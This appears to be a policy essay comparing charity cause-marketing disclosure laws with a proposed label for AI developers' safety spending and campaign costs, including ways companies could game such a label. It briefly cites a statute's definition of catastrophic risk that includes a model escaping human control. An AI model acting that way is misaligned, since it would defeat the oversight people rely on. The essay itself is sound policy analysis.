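State laws bind companies that advertise that their sales will help a charity, usually under the term "commercial co-venturer". Horne counted about twenty states with such laws. All of them required a written contract with the charity, but only eleven made the company disclose the amount of the gift. More recently, Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) says that a company may have to register in up to seven states, while Mondaq's *Don't Let Your Commercial Co-Venture Stall* puts that number at nine and counts more than 30 states with some law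 on the subject. These counts may cover different kinds of law.

New York's statute requires every advertisement of this type to state what the charity is expected to receive. Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. Executive Law Section 174-C* allows the company to give a dollar amount, a percentage of gross proceeds, a part of the price or "other consideration or benefit". The section doesn't mention caps or dates. This gives companies a lot of discretion, which is probably why Schneiderman thought guidance was necessary.

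Many of the other state requirements produce paperwork for officials. In Alabama, a company pays a $100 fee, posts a $10,000 bond and files each contract with the state, according to Perlman & Perlman's *Commercial Co-venturer (“CCV”) Registration and Reporting Requirements* (2025). In New Jersey, the duty falls on the charity, which must file the contract at least 10 days before the promotion starts and report on it within 40 days after the contract expires, according to Perlman & Perlman's *Nonprofit State Registration & Reporting Obligations for Commercial Co-venturer (CCV) Promotions* (2025). An investigator could compare the contract with the report to see whether the company gave what it promised, but a shopper in a supermarket sees neither document.

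In England and Wales, the Charities Act 1992 requires a business that promises charity money from its sales to name the charity and state the amount it will give. If it doesn't yet know the amount, it must give the most accurate estimate it reasonably can, so "a portion of the proceeds" would not be enough. Leaving out the statement is a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The business also needs a written agreement with the charity.

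The rules differ in what they tell the public:

| Fact | New York best practices | BBB Standard 19 | New York statute | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift per purchase | Yes, in dollars or as a share of the price | Yes, actual or expected | Yes, expected, in several forms | Yes, actual or estimated |
| Charity's name | Yes | Only in its example | No | Yes |
| Cap or minimum | Yes | Yes | No | Not separately |
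| Dates | Yes | Yes | No | Not separately |
| Total raised | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost of the advertising | No | No | No | No |

None of these rules or practices would show whether a company spent more on promoting its gift than on the gift itself. New York's practices come closest, because someone who knows the total raised needs only the advertising budget to make the comparison.

### The federal test for deception

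The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a misleading tie-in without any special rule, because federal law bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. Several federal courts first work out what the advertisement claims, including what it only implies.

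A true claim can still mislead buyers. Horne gives an example from the FTC's guides on environmental marketing, in which a manufacturer raises a package's recycled content from 2 percent to 3 percent and labels it "50% more recycled content than before". The arithmetic is right, but buyers will probably think the package contains much more recycled material than it used to.

The FTC also considered what a charity's name implied when Eskimo Pie, an ice cream company, called itself a "proud partner" of the American Diabetes Association. The agency said the association's name and logo suggested that it endorsed the company's "Sugar Freedom" products. The association had only sold the rights to use its name and logo to raise money.

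Horne argues that "a portion of the proceeds" meets both conditions for deception. Research on wording found that people overestimate such donations, which makes the phrase likely to mislead. It also found that the donation people expect affects which product they choose, which makes the phrase material.

I think her first point needs more support than she gives it. The overestimates she cites came mainly from offers of a percentage of profit. The widely scattered guesses about "a portion" show that people were confused, but not that most guessed too high. A company could also dispute her second point by citing the later study of "pay what you want" sales, in which customers cared whether the firm gave but hardly at all about how much. That defense would be much harder to make if the company gave nothing.

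### The Benckiser case

Benckiser Consumer Products, which sold household cleaners, advertised that part of the proceeds from its EarthRite line would go to nonprofit environmental groups, but it had donated nothing. The FTC published a proposed settlement in March 1996 and the final order in January 1997. The order banned Benckiser from misrepresenting its donations again and required any similar claims in future to disclose clearly how the company would determine the amount donated.

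As of 2013, Horne knew of no other FTC case over a tie-in. The case was easy because the portion donated was zero, so the agency didn't need to decide how a reasonable shopper would interpret "a portion". The settlement was also weaker than New York's later guidance, because it required disclosing a method rather than an amount. Benckiser could apparently have complied by promising "10 percent of the profit", a phrase that even people with accounting training tend to misjudge.

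### Horne's proposed guidelines

Horne wanted the FTC to publish guides for tie-ins, as it had for environmental claims. Such guides tell companies what the agency considers deceptive. They aren't binding law, but a company that ignores them risks a case under the existing ban on deception. Horne thought the FTC could probably issue guides for tie-ins without the long public comment process that new regulations need, but it doesn't appear to have issued any.

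Her draft would require any label or advertisement that promises to benefit a charity to state the charity's name, the donation in dollars, any maximum or minimum, and the length of the campaign. In her invented examples, a perfume label could promise $1 a bottle but not "5% of the profits". A cereal advertisement would have to say that its offer covers only October, because someone who buys a box in November might otherwise think that she has given 50 cents.

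The draft is stricter than New York's practices about the donation amount, since it wouldn't accept a percentage of the price. This seems a little fussy when a product has one fixed price, but it would help when the price varies between shops.

The draft is weaker in other ways. In one of Horne's examples, a yogurt company complies by printing "up to $200,000" on its advertisements. Reebok would also have complied on that point, because it stated its $750,000 cap, even though it couldn't alert customers when it reached the cap. The draft also doesn't require companies to publish the total afterwards.

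Horne thinks stricter rules are very unlikely to make companies give up tie-ins, because Komen and the Breast Cancer Research Foundation already required similar disclosures by contract and had close to 250 corporate partners between them. This is decent evidence that large companies can tolerate the rules. But that figure includes only companies that accepted the terms, and a small firm might find them more of a burden than Ford does.

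### The free-speech objection

A more serious objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to make people say things. Courts give ordinary advertising less protection than other speech. The government may ban misleading advertising, but it may restrict honest advertising only if the rule directly advances a substantial government interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

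Requests for charitable donations get much stronger protection because they also spread ideas and argue for causes. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what percentage of their money reached the charity. In 2003 it considered a case against telemarketers who kept 85 cents of every dollar while telling people that a significant amount would go to a veterans' group. The Court held that states may prosecute this kind of fraud, but failing to disclose the fundraiser's share isn't fraud by itself.

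If courts treated a pink yogurt lid like one of those phone calls, Horne's guidelines would be at risk of being struck down. Most companies with tie-ins don't try to deceive anyone, and a rule that forces them to disclose the gift closely resembles the one the Court rejected.

Horne's answer relies on a 1989 case about a Tupperware party in a student dormitory. The hosts taught home economics as well as selling containers, and argued that this made the party more than a sales pitch. The Court disagreed, because people can sell housewares without teaching home economics. Horne reasons that selling yogurt and discussing breast cancer can likewise be done separately. By contrast, a telemarketer raising money for veterans has nothing else to sell.

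Her argument is strong for yogurt but weaker for businesses whose trade is itself a form of fundraising. In 2023, Washington State's supreme court held that the First Amendment protected the marketing of Value Village, a for-profit thrift shop chain that the state's attorney general had accused of misleading people about how their purchases helped charities. The chain also collects donated goods on behalf of charities, which makes it more like the telemarketers than like Yoplait. Still, the ruling shows that a company selling things for profit doesn't always fall under the looser rules for advertising.

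Horne also acknowledges that the Supreme Court may be moving toward stronger protection for advertising. Her guidelines would be safest from legal challenge where there is good evidence that omitting a fact misleads people, as with an undisclosed donation cap.

### Compliance, enforcement and sales

There is little good evidence on how many companies follow these rules. A proper test would sample pink products each October and count how many state the gift, the cap and the dates. Charities' accounts of their own partnerships are encouraging but not conclusive. In BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Contemplating Cause-Related Marketing* (2024), the Ovarian Cancer Research Alliance says it gives each corporate partner New York's best practices, which Schneiderman had published twelve years earlier. The Giving Kitchen, which helps food service workers in emergencies, says it checks all marketing material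 for the amount, cap, minimum and dates. But both are accredited charities, which have to meet Standard 19, so they are probably more careful than most.

It is also unclear how often states have enforced their tie-in laws since 2012. States can act together, which matters because Horne's main complaint about state enforcement was that Georgia could get money from Yoplait only for its own shoppers. Regulatory Oversight (2026) reports that ten attorneys general reached a joint $4.25 million settlement in December 2025 with Menards, a home improvement chain, over allegations that included deceptive rebate advertising. Rebates are similar to tie-ins, since both promise to pay out part of the money after the sale. A similar group could bring a case about a hidden donation cap. New York also updated its general consumer protection law in December 2025, which may make it easier for the state to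 act alone.

Wu's *California Amended Key Fundraising Platform Rules* describes a state law that stopped fundraising websites from collecting for charities that weren't in good standing with the authorities. When it took effect in 2023, thousands of charities lost online donations, many because of minor paperwork problems. Some waited months for overloaded agencies to clear them, and California eased the law in September 2026. A rule that only made companies print the amount of a gift would be unlikely to block donations in this way, but one that made them register first might.

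The effect on sales and donations is no better documented. Schneiderman predicted that clear labels would encourage people to buy by making them more confident about where their money was going. That may be true for a generous offer, but probably not for a company with a low cap, given the finding that "up to" wording made people think less of the company.

The alliance's 2024 guide includes a survey that gives some reason to doubt that shoppers will demand better labels. In December 2023 it asked more than 2,100 US adults about a product with the statement "Your purchase of this product helps XYZ charity", which gives no amount at all:

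| Response | Ages 26 to 41 | Ages 77 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks "very little" of the price goes to the charity | 28% | 55% |
| Thinks "a lot" of the price goes to the charity | 18% | 4% |
| Is bothered by the lack of detail | 18% | 45% |

The younger group was also the most likely of any age group to say a charity promise would make them buy, at 40 percent. So the people who respond most to tie-ins are among the least troubled by vague ones, and a company that sells mainly to them has little commercial reason to be more specific unless a charity or regulator insists.

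## A disclosure rule for AI developers' safety claims

Charity rules make companies disclose the gift but not the cost of advertising it. Newer laws in California and New York require AI developers to publish safety information and prohibit them from making some false safety claims. California's law doesn't require developers to publish what they spend on safety or on publicizing it, and New York's doesn't appear to either.

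### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from the model helping someone make a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside evaluators. The required topics don't include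 how much money, staff or compute goes to safety.

The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a developer advertises that 20 percent of its compute goes to safety when it knows the real figure is 6 percent. California's attorney general could probably argue that the advertisement misleads people about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The argument would be much weaker if most of the "safety" work was about keeping a chatbot polite. A developer that only advertises "safety comes first" gives the state almost nothing to disprove. Because the law penalizes false figures but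 doesn't require developers to publish any, a cautious developer may publish none.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The state might count each misleading statement as a separate violation, which would increase the total fine for a long campaign. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban on false statements without facing this fine.

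SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the framework included a resource pledge like OpenAI's 20 percent, the developer couldn't quietly weaken the pledge, and breaking it would be a violation. But developers choose whether to include such a pledge, and both consequences give them good reason to leave it out.

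New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, it also bans misleading statements about frameworks, with the same good-faith exception as California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If its powers extend that far, this office could require a spending figure without a new law.

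The federal ban on deceptive practices also applies to AI developers. A true statement could violate it if, for example, buyers mistook a share of research compute for a share of the whole budget and chose a product because of that mistake.

Much other safety disclosure is voluntary. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. Axios reports that only five of nine companies completed the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond.

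### Existing proposals

The closest proposal to a spending disclosure would have developers regularly report how they divide their compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Lifland, who wants to slow AI development, calls this a verified compute allocation disclosure. Auditors would check that the compute they could see was used as the company claimed, and that the company was not hiding any other compute.

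Dean and Larsen set out how a developer could do this:

1. Log every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip and other details, such as who ran it.
2. Convert the different chips to a common unit, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories.
3. Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research.
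4. Have an outside auditor verify the report.

They suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

But a report designed to slow AI wouldn't be precise enough to check a safety claim. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is small compared with the 64 percent that goes to capability research in their invented example. It is larger than the 4 percent that goes to other research, though, so a developer could report that 4 percent without doing any of that research.

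The categories would also need changing. Westover and Sheffield's proposed definition of capability research excludes some narrow product work, so "other research" isn't the same as safety research. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense for slowing AI but would miss safety work that consists mostly of people reading and thinking.

Anthropic proposed something similar in its September measurements, where it recommended compute allocation as a public metric and said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor it. Gan cites an AI Futures Project proposal that goes further. It would set a minimum fraction of compute for safety research and have developers share the results.

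Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. Figures for safety spending and the cost of safety campaigns would fit well there, because both help the public judge what a company says about those risks.

Shareholders can also ask a company for figures, but at Anthropic a resolution on safety spending couldn't pass without the co-founders' support. According to the cover of Anthropic's stock market filing, a company controlled by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. If every other shareholder voted for the resolution, the founders might be embarrassed into publishing the figure, but they wouldn't have to.

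None of these proposals includes the cost of the safety campaign. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. Disclosure matters much more for a safety campaign, because the campaign is aimed at the public.

### What a safety label would contain

A label for safety promises could take most of its fields from the charity rules:

| Field | What the developer would state | Closest charity rule |
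|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which work counts as safety | New York: the charity and its mission |
| Amount and form | Dollars, with compute and credits valued at cost | New York: the gift in dollars or as a share of the price |
| Base and date | What any percentage is a share of, and on what date | New York: avoid "profits" and "proceeds" |
| Ceiling and minimum | The most and the least it will provide | New York and BBB Standard 19 |
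| Period | Start, end and payment schedule | New York and BBB Standard 19 |
| Recipient | The team or outside organisation | England and Wales: name the charity |
| Provided so far | A running total | New York: publish the total raised |
| Campaign cost | What it spent on publicising the promise | None |

Breast Cancer Action once told shoppers to ask how much the company spent on marketing the product, and the last field brings back that question.

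The definition of safety spending is the hardest field to standardise. If each developer writes its own, readers can't compare two labels, but agreeing on a single official definition would mean settling questions that researchers still dispute. A workable compromise would require separate totals for four kinds of work: research that helps only safety, research that also improves the product, safeguards on models already in use, and grants to outside researchers. Readers could then add up the categories they accept as safety spending. Political gifts would be listed separately.

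The campaign cost should include production, agency fees, staff time and the price of the advertising space. If a commercial is about both safety and the product, the developer could report a range, from the cost of the safety part to the cost of the whole commercial.

Labelling only specific promises would leave a large gap, because developers could avoid the rule by running ads that evoke a mood without promising anything specific. Anthropic's "There's hope in hard questions" commercial, for example, promised no amount, so it wouldn't need a label.

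So large developers should also publish a yearly statement of their safety spending and safety campaign costs, whether or not they have promised anything. The requirement could apply to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Applying it only to developers who talk about safety would also penalise them for raising the subject. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic already tells investors its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

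### A label for OpenAI's 2023 pledge

This is how the label would look for OpenAI's promise of compute for superintelligence alignment, using public information:

| Field | OpenAI's compute pledge |
|---|---|
| Definition | Work on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment"; no list of what counts |
| Amount and form | Compute; quantity and dollar value unknown |
| Base and date | 20% of the compute secured by July 5, 2023; whether this includes chips on order is unknown |
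| Ceiling and minimum | Fixed by the 2023 base; quantity unknown |
| Period | Four years, to July 2027; yearly schedule unknown |
| Recipient | The Superalignment team and others until May 2024; unknown since |
| Provided so far | Unknown |
| Campaign cost | Unknown |

Every field has a gap, even though the pledge looked precise and OpenAI published its wording. The company could have filled most of these gaps when it announced the pledge. With a yearly schedule, its researchers would have known how much compute to expect. A running total would have let outsiders check the team's complaints about compute as they arose and see any compute that other teams used on the same problem.

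The label can't show whether 20 percent was enough, or whether the research would have worked.

A label for OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project would be much more complete, with the campaign cost as the main blank.

### How a developer could game the label

The easiest trick is to relabel product work as safety research. Publishing a random sample of projects makes this riskier. If the auditor picks projects in proportion to the compute they use, and a fraction *q* of the claimed safety compute really went to product work, the chance that a sample of *k* projects contains at least one of the relabelled ones is roughly

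chance = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

With Dean and Larsen's example of 30 projects:

| Share of claimed safety compute that is relabelled | Chance that the sample contains some of it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 99.9% |

If relabelling is widespread, a single sample would therefore almost certainly include some of it, and if it is small-scale, a few samples probably would. But readers may not recognise it from the company's descriptions, especially when the work also improves safety, so the auditor should also see the sampled projects' code and results.

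A developer could also choose a favourable week to report. Suppose safety research uses 5 units of compute every week, while the whole company uses 200 units a week in the half of the year when it trains a large model and 50 a week in the other half. Safety's share is 2.5 percent in the busy weeks and 10 percent in the quiet ones. The weekly percentages average 6.25 percent, but safety gets only 260 of the year's 6,500 units, or 4 percent. The label should use the yearly figure of 4 percent. A yearly total would also remove any doubt about whether the week behind Anthropic's 6 percent was typical.

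Developers can manipulate the total too. If safety gets 6 of a developer's 100 units of compute, the developer can raise the reported share to 10 percent by moving 40 units of capability research to another company's machines and leaving them off the report. Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most, and recommend that companies state that they aren't using it this way. An auditor can check by comparing the compute on the label with the company's payments to its suppliers. If Anthropic's label accounted for only $6 billion of its nearly $10 billion compute expense in the third quarter of 2026, the company would have to explain the gap.

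A developer could also overstate its spending on free credits, such as those for Project Glasswing, by valuing them at list price. The label should count only the credits that recipients have used, valued at what it cost the developer to provide them, and could print the list value next to that figure.

A developer could inflate the cost of its own safety team's compute in the same way. Suppose the team uses 10 million chip-hours, which cost the company $2 each but would cost a cloud customer $5. The true cost is $20 million, but the developer could report $50 million by charging the team the customer price. It could also charge the team for its most expensive short-term compute contracts. Using the average cost of all the company's compute, taken from audited accounts, would prevent both tricks.

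A developer could also understate its safety advertising by moving the cost into other budgets. It might split the cost of a safety commercial among a product launch, a "public education" programme and the policy team, and record the production company's bill under general expenses. An auditor could prevent this by starting from the advertisements instead of the budgets. The developer would list every paid safety message and everyone who paid for it, including partners and nonprofits it funds, and the auditor would trace the invoices. The auditor could then compare the list with outside estimates, such as iSpot's television figures, to see whether anything large was missing.

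Unpaid publicity would remain outside the rule, because trying to price interviews and essays would probably create more arguments than it settled.

### Who would check the figures

The label needs an accountant to check the amounts and an AI evaluator with inside access to check the categories. An accountant can confirm that a developer paid $50 million for a project described as safety work, but probably can't tell whether that description is accurate. An evaluator such as METR can judge the research but isn't set up to audit a marketing budget.

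Putting the figures in a financial filing would help because investors rely on such figures and false ones can lead to lawsuits. But a filing doesn't guarantee that they are correct, and the cover of Anthropic's carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Dean and Larsen expect executives to try harder to get a figure right if they could be liable for it, but acknowledge that some executives might still lie, or might not know what their staff were hiding.

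METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine this kind of data. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani, but donors may not be willing to pay for the many more people needed to audit every large developer each year. A regulator could fund the audits through a levy on developers, without letting any company choose its own examiner.

Employees could report false labels. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A marketing manager who knew that the stated campaign cost was false wouldn't be covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If the state added the label requirement to SB 53, it should extend this protection to the people who prepare the label.

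### Objections to the rule

Developers' most serious practical objection would be that the figures reveal trade secrets. A rival that knew exactly how much compute a developer used for each kind of research could learn something about its plans. In its October post on evaluators, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offered evaluators deep access instead.

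But the label needs much less detail than that. Anthropic had already published safety's approximate share of its research compute a month earlier, and its stock market filing gives its total compute expense. A yearly safety total would add little that a competitor could use. SB 53's redaction rule would be a good model for the supporting detail. It lets developers remove trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The label rule should also bar developers from redacting the totals.

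If even the totals were too sensitive to publish, the auditor could publish ranges instead, such as $1 billion to $2 billion for safety spending and less than $100 million for the campaign. These ranges would still show which was larger.

Compliance should cost the biggest companies little. If logging, auditing and legal work came to $5 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would take in that much revenue in about 40 minutes. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, it would be 1 percent of revenue, a real burden if the company isn't profitable. Smaller developers could file a shorter statement listing only what they spend on safety staff, compute and advertising.

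The label might also reward spending over results. A developer could improve its label by hiring hundreds of people to do useless safety research. In one version of Gan's economic model, moving compute early from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, but the model assumes that safety research reduces the danger, which a critic of a particular developer's research would dispute. SB 53 already makes large developers summarise their risk assessments and results when they release an AI model. The label could link to those summaries, though readers would still have to judge the work for themselves.

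Anthropic might say that a disclosure rule is too modest. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state transparency laws but argues that, at the current pace of development, transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and governments need to do more. This is a strong argument against relying only on labels, but not against having them, because a government that wanted to do more would need much of the same information.

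The free-speech objection is harder to answer for AI developers than for yogurt makers. A label that corrects a specific promise resembles an ordinary advertising rule, and a company that says it will give 20 percent has little ground to object to saying what the 20 percent is a share of. But developers could argue that a commercial about whether AI will escape human control is part of a public debate and deserves the stronger protection that courts give charitable appeals. They could add that an official definition of safety would force them to endorse the state's side of that debate.

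Horne's reply for charity tie-ins partly applies here, since a developer can sell Claude or ChatGPT without discussing human extinction. Letting developers add their own definition beside the standard totals would also weaken the complaint. The yearly statement is more open to the complaint than the label is, because it would apply even to a company that had made no claim. A cautious legislature could therefore require the label for specific promises first and collect the yearly figures through financial reporting, which already requires companies to disclose much that they would prefer to keep private.

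Customers could also ask for the label without a law requiring it. Komen can impose terms on companies that want to use its name. No safety charity has that power over AI developers, but large corporate customers might. If Amodei is right that businesses choose Anthropic partly for its safety, a bank could require a completed label before signing a large contract.
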